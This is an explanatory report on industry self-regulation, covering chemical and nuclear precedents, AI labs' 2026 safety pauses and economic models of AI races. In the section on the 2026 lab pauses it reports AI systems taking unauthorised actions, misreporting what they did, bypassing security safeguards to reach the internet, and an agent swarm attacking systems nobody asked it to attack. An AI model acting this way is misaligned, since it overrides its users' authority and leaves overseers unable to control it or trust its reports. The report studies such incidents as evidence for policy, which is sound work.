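The study used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of these companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

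King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and classed each plant as dirty or clean for its type depending on whether it emitted more or less than that. They then compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members, allowing for how dirty, large and well known each company was.

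Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others of their type, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly changes, but larger than chance would easily explain. In a separate comparison of total emissions, yearly reductions sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members after the programme began, but by only about 2 among members.

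King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically clear. That test is weak because its estimate of membership's effect relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Still, the evidence is fairly strong that membership did not greatly reduce emissions.

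King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may still have helped by drawing attention to companies that had not joined and pushing them to improve. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had improved mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

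Membership could also protect a careless company. If every member displays the same badge, regulators and customers find it harder to tell which ones are trying. After an accident, a company could point to its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two related problems. Poor performers have the most to gain from joining, and once inside they can do less than they promised. An AI safety pledge would have both problems if any lab could sign it and nobody checked compliance.

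The results for accidents are much better than those for pollution. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied nearly 3,000 chemical plants and estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. In a companion study, they found that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Companies chose whether to join, so both estimates depend on how well the studies accounted for that choice.

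If both are right, the likely explanation is who gets hurt. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and can kill its staff, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if nobody enforces it. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. AI labs would probably also adopt shared advice on stopping thieves from copying their models, since theft hurts the lab. They would have less reason to spend money on preventing harm to strangers.

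By 2002 the association had tightened the programme by replacing the old codes with a single management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification. It then required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report said his work with Lenox had directly helped to bring about reform. Certification makes it harder for companies to join in name only, but confirming that a company has a system for managing pollution doesn't establish that it pollutes less.

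### The nuclear operators' inspectorate

Nuclear operators had a stronger reason to worry about one another. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made the same mistake but corrected it in time, and nobody passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

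In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such warnings and inspect plants. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch crews at work, read maintenance records and interview staff. They then meet the plant's managers to discuss the problems they found, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

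INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows them to the operators' chief executives at a private annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know that an accident at that plant could close their own. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the main study of INPO, considered this peer pressure very effective.

Poor grades also cost money. The operators jointly own a company that insures their plants against damage and long shutdowns, and it considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO can also suspend its approval of a plant's training programmes, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, relies on that approval.

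The NRC's power to close a plant matters most. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown its own assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" because INPO seldom needed to call on it, but every operator knew it was there.

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of peer pressure without the regulator. INPO repeatedly criticised its management in the 1980s, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's opinion carried far more weight once the plant was earning nothing. After INPO told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, the chief executive and president soon left.

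Secrecy encourages managers to speak openly to inspectors, but it also keeps the public from knowing which plants are dangerous. A public-interest group sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in 1992. The court ruled that the NRC could withhold information that a company gave it voluntarily and would not normally make public. An AI body like INPO would have to decide whether candour from labs justified leaving customers and the public uninformed.

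### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since 1980. Back then, a reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in a year of normal running. By the early 1990s this had fallen to about once a year, and it is lower still today. Each shutdown is a sign that something has gone wrong, and it puts stress on equipment. Plants produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Workers' exposure to radiation also fell sharply.

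It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s, and some of the worst plants closed. Economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) traced part of the later rise in output to deregulation and to a few companies buying many of the plants. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemical makers.

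The absence of another meltdown makes a very high risk unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the safety programme is good or mediocre. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If the true risk were one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 64 percent. If the risk were five times higher, the chance would still be about 10 percent.

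There was also at least one near miss. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The owner had run the plant for years despite signs of a leak, and had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection. INPO and the NRC had both visited the plant regularly without finding the damage.

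After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators around the world formed an international version of INPO, which also sends teams of peers to inspect plants. Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a member but was poorly prepared for the tsunami that led to three meltdowns there in 2011. Japan's regulator had not forced it to prepare. The association later made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency planning and aspects of plant design. Peer inspection evidently did not make up for a weak regulator, although the reviews had not been designed to look for tsunami risks.

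INPO probably made American plants safer. It gave operators a working system for passing on warnings, which they had lacked before Three Mile Island, and the improvement was broad and lasting. But the evidence that INPO contributed is mostly Rees's detailed account of how it changed managers' behaviour, since the performance figures alone can't separate its effect from the regulator's.

### The conditions that differed

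| Arrangement | Who bore the cost of harm | Inspection of members | Penalty for doing too little | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American carmakers, 1955–69 | Mostly the public | None | None | California from the early 1960s; little federal regulation until 1968 |
| German carmakers, 2009–14 | Mostly the public | None | None | Legal limits, with poor checks of emissions on the road |
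| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Neighbours, and the industry's reputation | Self-assessment | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Environmental regulators, who did not enforce the codes |
| INPO | The public, and operators jointly | Peer teams about every two years | Bad grades, higher premiums, loss of training approval | A regulator that could close plants |

INPO had all four conditions, so these cases can't show which one mattered most. A shared reputation is not enough, because the chemical companies had one too. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but have no stake in the result. Members are poor judges of one another because they might punish a rival to gain an advantage or spare one in return for leniency.

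Shared liability needs inspection to work. American law makes all nuclear operators contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Each operator's contribution is currently capped at about $160 million per reactor. Suppose an accident caused $10 billion of damage beyond the first layer of insurance, and 100 reactors shared the bill equally. The owner of the reactor at fault would pay $100 million and the others $9.9 billion. The others would have a strong reason to monitor that owner, but the owner would have less reason to be careful than if it paid the whole bill. Pooling the cost of AI accidents without giving labs a right to inspect one another could therefore make each lab more careless.

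The nuclear operators also had an advantage over AI labs because they were hardly rivals. In the 1980s most were local monopolies whose prices the states set, so they could usually recover the cost of safety from their customers. An operator that helped another run its plant better lost no sales. Competition need not destroy such a system once it exists. Many plants began selling power in competitive markets around 2000, and Catherine Hausman (2014) found no sign that safety got worse at those that changed hands. But even competing power companies have few secrets in how they run a reactor, whereas an inspector from a rival AI lab might learn training methods worth billions of dollars, so an AI inspectorate would probably need its own permanent staff.

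It would also need a regulator's backing, as would the standards body that AI companies have begun to discuss. Even with the NRC's support, INPO took more than eight years to bring about a change of leadership at Peach Bottom, and the design of the reactors there hardly changed in that time.

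## Single AI labs in 2026: what they spend on safety and when they stop

An AI lab acting alone can move much faster than the nuclear operators' inspectorate did at Peach Bottom. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to launch the next month and Anthropic postponed a training run, both without needing a rival's consent. Labs' published figures on their safety work are hard to compare, so these decisions better show what a single lab will give up for safety.

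### What the labs disclose

In 2026 Anthropic described two increases in its safety work in terms of how many staff it moved. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to its security, reliability and privacy teams. In November the company said it was also moving more than 100 technical staff out of the teams that make its models more capable (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Some of them would work on alignment, or getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.

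The combined total of 250 overstates the number of extra safety staff, because the product engineers were to return to their old jobs once their teams had met certain security criteria. Some of the reliability and privacy work also probably does little to prevent a catastrophe.

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. The same month, Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team reported that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. The team had therefore nearly doubled since the start of 2023, though doubling is easier for a small team than for a large one.

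Staff numbers also leave out computing power, which may cost far more than the people who use it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power from the filing. At an assumed $1 million each, a hundred engineers would cost $100 million a year. If Anthropic spread the $800 billion evenly over ten years, one percent would be $800 million a year. A small shift in how a lab divides its computing power could therefore matter more than a large transfer of staff.

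A lab's reported safety spending also depends on what it counts as safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. In their invented example, a lab spends 4 percent on research that doesn't aim at capability and another 4 percent on classifiers, programs that screen what users ask for and what the model answers. The lab could defensibly report a safety share of either 4 or 8 percent. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which could mean a tenth or a half.

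Independent ratings do not fill this gap, because they mostly grade policies and disclosures. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. A lab could earn a better grade by publishing more, without doing any more safety work.

### What became of the 20 percent pledge

In 2023, OpenAI pledged computing power to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

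Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their safety team less than a year after founding it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never delivered the share of computing power it promised.

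OpenAI moved the work into other research groups, so some of the promised computing power may still have gone to safety, but outsiders couldn't check. OpenAI had made the promise to one of its own teams, and management could refuse that team's requests. Sematech's members, by contrast, owed their dues to partners who would have noticed a missing payment.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a couple of weeks later, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It planned to add the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The new model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

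OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release a new AI model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it kept to what a user had authorised, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

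These two faults make each other worse. A model that exceeds its instructions is easier to manage if it reports doing so afterwards, and the main appeal of GPT-6.1 Astra was that people would supervise it less. OpenAI treated worse results on two tests as sufficient reason to cancel, without waiting for the model to harm a customer. Boeing had similar evidence about the 737 MAX's software and kept it from the regulator.

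The setback seems to have been modest. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer for an upgrade. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime.

Cancelling a release also does nothing to reduce the risks a model poses inside the company. That same September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

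### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

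Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision, which sets it apart from the other stops that autumn.

| Announced or made | What stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by 1 September | Some training and new product features | Claude had taken unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model had reached the internet without permission |
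| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety tests |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard for alignment and security |

In the first three cases, the lab paused after something had already gone wrong. Pausing after a failure works as long as early failures are small. Fortune (2026) quoted Roon, a well-known pseudonymous AI commentator, who welcomed the first pauses but asked the labs to act before a loss of control next time. Anthropic did roughly what Roon had asked in November.

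*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. One reader of the post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and needed its chips for the next stage anyway, in which case the delay would have set it back little. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a sham. I would give more weight to the transfer of more than 100 people out of capability work than to the dates, because the transfer is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

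### How much time did the delay buy?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He says the effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can keep improving their training methods with existing models, so the postponed run can start with better methods.

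Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants this as a first step toward slowing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Lifland expects the wait to have a larger effect than the training delay, provided Anthropic keeps to it while AI takes over AI research. It would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

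Repeated waits add up, but slowly, because research continues on the older model during each one. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it. During the 14-day wait, researchers using the older model do work that would take about 9.3 days with the new one. They lose about 4.7 days per model, or 28 days over six models. If all research stopped during each wait, they would lose 84 days.

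Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This does little to confirm Lifland's result, because both depend on the same assumptions about how fast AI will speed up research. Outcomes also vary widely around the medians.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a canyon. The whole package does look weak as a way of slowing capability, since it delays the danger by only two or three days, but that figure leaves out how much better prepared Anthropic will be. 100 people working on security and alignment for the six weeks alone would put in more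 than 11 person-years. How much that lowers the risk depends on what they find, which no model of capability can predict.

### What Amodei says one company cannot do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

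He did not think a slowdown would have made sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models show deception and cheating that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. In the first, Anthropic would give outside evaluators, from groups such as the non-profit METR, much the same access as employees. The second is for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. But OpenAI's policy chief said that month that the labs needed no antitrust waiver to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic,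 Google on AI Safety* (2026). The third step is coordination with China and other authoritarian states.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed for a joint slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days. The law would also let the government block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the proposed minimum. The difference roughly measures how much restraint Anthropic is willing to show before its rivals have to match it.

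He still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years rather than one or two.

Amodei thinks one careful company can influence the others. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. The research models in earlier sections leave out this kind of spillover, in which rivals copy a practice to compete for staff. It probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that take little money or time to copy, such as hiring evaluators, rather than a six-week delay.

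There are reasons to be suspicious of Anthropic's call for every lab to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic also told investors something rather different. As Mowshowitz reads its share filing, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also concluded that Anthropic would host evaluators on its own but would wait for the whole industry to join before adopting other kinds of pacing. The November delay went somewhat further than that.

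### Who can overrule the management

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion by late November. But ordinary shareholders would struggle to stop a delay they disliked. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

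Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust, so the company's restraint depends heavily on what its founders believe. The trust is the obvious check on a chief executive who wants to move too fast, since a board majority can normally dismiss the chief executive, but Mowshowitz saw it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

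Under a restructuring completed in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. A committee of the foundation, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can order the company to halt a release on safety grounds. At the time of the restructuring, though, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation provided little outside check.

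A board's formal powers can be weak in practice. OpenAI's non-profit board was entitled to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft if it would hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute was not simply about safety, but any board that tried to halt a profitable project against the wishes of staff and investors would face the same threat. By contrast, France's nuclear regulator could refuse ITER permission to weld because it did not depend on keeping ITER's engineers.

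### Easy to start, easy to undo

Anthropic could delay its training run without a vote among rivals. In the first section's example of five honest reviewers, a consortium that required unanimity would block two out of three justified halts. Real members would also have commercial reasons to object, so a single lab's advantage here is probably large.

The same freedom lets a lab change its mind. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It replaced the policy with a substantially different version on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down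 alone. Nine months later, it did slow down alone, for six weeks. Anthropic was evidently more willing to choose a short delay than to remain committed to an open-ended one.

Labs can make their stops harder to undo by setting the conditions for resuming in advance. In September, Anthropic required its reassigned product teams to meet security criteria before they could go back to building features. Setting only a restart date is weaker, because the lab can resume on that date even if the work isn't finished.

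OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs adopt common limits for whole models, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. No lab would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures, which labs rarely share. But he noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable.

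Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could tell the public whether the delay is genuine and whether the company keeps to its 14 days. That would make it more embarrassing to quietly abandon either one. But as Amodei describes the role, the evaluators check and report, and cannot prevent a training run from starting.

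## Economic models: how the number of AI labs affects speed and safety

Economists have modeled the pressure on each lab not to slow down alone. In most of their models, a race among more labs is faster and more dangerous. The models help estimate what an agreement between labs could achieve if the labs kept to it, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a real consortium would reach one.

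Models of how the number of AI labs affects speed and safety go back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each lab has a capability, which is the speed it could reach with no precautions, and every precaution slows it down. The fastest lab wins, and its safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same set-up, explains the model's measure of "enmity" between labs. At an enmity of 0, a lab values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, and at 1 it gains nothing from a rival's success.

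Suppose the leading lab is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second lab could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it would, because it gets nothing if it loses. The leader is secure only if it cuts its own safety to 0.2, since the second lab would then have to give up safety altogether to overtake it. In general, the highest safety level at which a leader is secure is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

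Extra labs increase the risk of disaster by shrinking the best lab's lead over the second best. If the labs' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two labs and a sixth with five. With enmity at 1, the average risk of disaster therefore rises from 67 to 83 percent.

### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe, and its only drawback is that it delays AGI. When more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

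This result is relevant to mergers because two labs that merge usually keep their chips and staff. In the model, the merged lab would move some of those resources from speed to safety.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, yet still race. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

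Tan reached a similar result with a different model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Suppose AGI is worth 25 if it is safe, with 80 percent going to the first firm to build it and 20 percent to the second. Being first costs 10. There is a 20 percent chance that the AI is unsafe, in which case each firm loses 50. On average, the leader gains 16, spends 10 on building, and loses 10 from the possible catastrophe, for a total of −4. The follower gains 4 and loses 10, for a total of −6. Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. The risk of catastrophe doesn't change this preference, because the expected loss is the same for both. With these numbers, firms race whenever AGI is worth more than about 21, but the leader expects to come out ahead only if it is worth more than about 31. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide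 region".

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, extra resources also make AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work alongside their capability work, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power would therefore improve safety in a crowded industry but could reduce it in a concentrated one. By the same logic, public money like the funding that matched Sematech's dues would be more likely to improve safety with three AI labs than with ten.

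Consolidation looks most useful when it reduces the number of firms from above the critical number to below it. Each remaining firm is then under less pressure to hurry, and any further support it receives makes AGI safer. Dziuda suggests this combination of fewer competitors and more support. But consolidation improves overall welfare only in some versions of the model, presumably because slower development also delays the benefits of AGI. The result doesn't identify the critical number for real AI labs, so nobody knows whether the industry is now above it.

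### What a month of delay costs a racing lab

Gan's racing model quantifies competitive pressure in the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Slower labs have more time to learn about safety before they build each more dangerous system, but they also spend longer running the dangerous systems they already have. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future business.

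The model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur if none had happened yet. The hazards of successive months add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan then asks how much a month's delay by every lab would have to reduce H before a single lab would accept its own part of that delay. The answer is

Nr + k(N − 1)p

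Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of their value that profits lose by arriving a month later. The parameter k measures how strongly a head start affects which lab wins the main commercial prize, and p is that prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, or about 3 percent a year, and k at 0.075. At that value of k, each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a given rival by about 8 percent, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

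For example, suppose three labs each have a business worth $100 billion, and the winner also gets a prize worth $300 billion. The prize is half of the $600 billion total, so p is 0.5. If no lab is ahead, each has a one in three chance of winning and an expected stake of $200 billion.

If one lab delays by a month, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it $5 billion. Receiving its profits a month later costs another $0.5 billion, for a total of $5.5 billion, or 2.75 percent of its stake. The delay must therefore lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0275 to be worthwhile. But this lab's systems cause only a third of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay by all three labs would have to lower the hazard by three times as much, 0.0825, before any of them would accept it. Gan calls this a hurdle of 8.3 percent a month. If the probability of catastrophe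 starts at 75 percent, a month's delay would have to lower it to about 73 percent.

With two labs, p rises to 0.6 and the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0 percent. A rule that set the same pace for every lab would lower the hurdle much further. No lab would lose its place in the race, so the $5 billion would drop out of the calculation, and the labs together would count all of the hazard. They would accept a month's delay that lowered the hazard by only 0.25 percent.

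| Arrangement | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize not tied to speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

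Going from three labs to two lowers the risk of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69. But this rule almost stops capability research and extends the timeline from 18 months to nearly six years, which few governments or investors would tolerate. If the rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, it could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent at best, only slightly below the chance with two labs racing freely.

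An agreement to split the prize equally, regardless of who finished first, might also slow the labs. The labs could remain separate and set their own pace, and the risk would still fall to 12 percent (fourth row of the table). The Airbus partners had this kind of arrangement, with each receiving a fixed share of the joint profit. If the labs still competed for the prize but each had to take into account the whole hazard that its own research adds, perhaps because of strict liability, the risk would fall to 33 percent.

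### One careful lab, or more safety work everywhere

Gan also calculates that if only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement from a rule for all three. Most of this reduction comes from the careful lab's own restraint. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not slowed.

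Milder restraint has much the same relative effect. The risk falls to 68 percent if one lab cuts its research to 10 percent of computing power, and to 52 percent if all three do. In the baseline case, the rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown.

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's more optimistic model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds that competitors' response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. A slight slowdown by one lab always makes the other slow down when there are two labs, but it makes the others speed up when there are four and the prize is worth three times each lab's ordinary business. One lab's caution is therefore more likely to spread in an industry that already has few labs.

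Requiring labs to do more safety work also lowers risk less than one might hope, because better safety makes delay less valuable to them and they speed up. In the baseline, each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety and 50 percent on capability research. If every lab had to spend 25 percent on safety, they would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

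This offset is probably too large. The labs in the model use 75 percent of their computing power for capability and 25 percent for safety, which leaves none for serving customers. They can do this because the model includes no revenue from customers during the period. Real labs that did the same would lose sales and have trouble paying for their chips.

The same offset would reduce the benefit of a successful research joint venture. If joint work made safety research 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their original pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, the labs respond by raising their capability research to 61 percent of computing power. The risk then falls only to 66 percent, so racing faster cancels about a quarter of the gain.

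### What the numbers depend on

The 75 percent risk for three racing labs is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then chose k to produce that result. The model can show how risk changes under other arrangements if these assumptions hold, but it provides no evidence for the assumptions themselves.

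If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. This is still a large improvement, but the gap is 21 points instead of 69. The size of the prize also matters a great deal. If the prize makes up a quarter of what the labs have at stake instead of half, three racing labs spend only 8 percent of their computing power on capability and the risk is 49 percent. Nobody knows how large the prize for leading in AI will be, or how much a month's head start will matter.

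In the model, delay is valuable only because labs learn about safety in the meantime. Without that learning, slowing down would just expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Amodei's argument for pacing depends on the same assumption.

Labs in the model also cannot choose how much safety work to do. Gan sets the amount and tries higher levels. The results therefore concern how fast labs develop AI, which is one form of safety investment, and cannot show whether a consortium's members would spend more or less on safety research.

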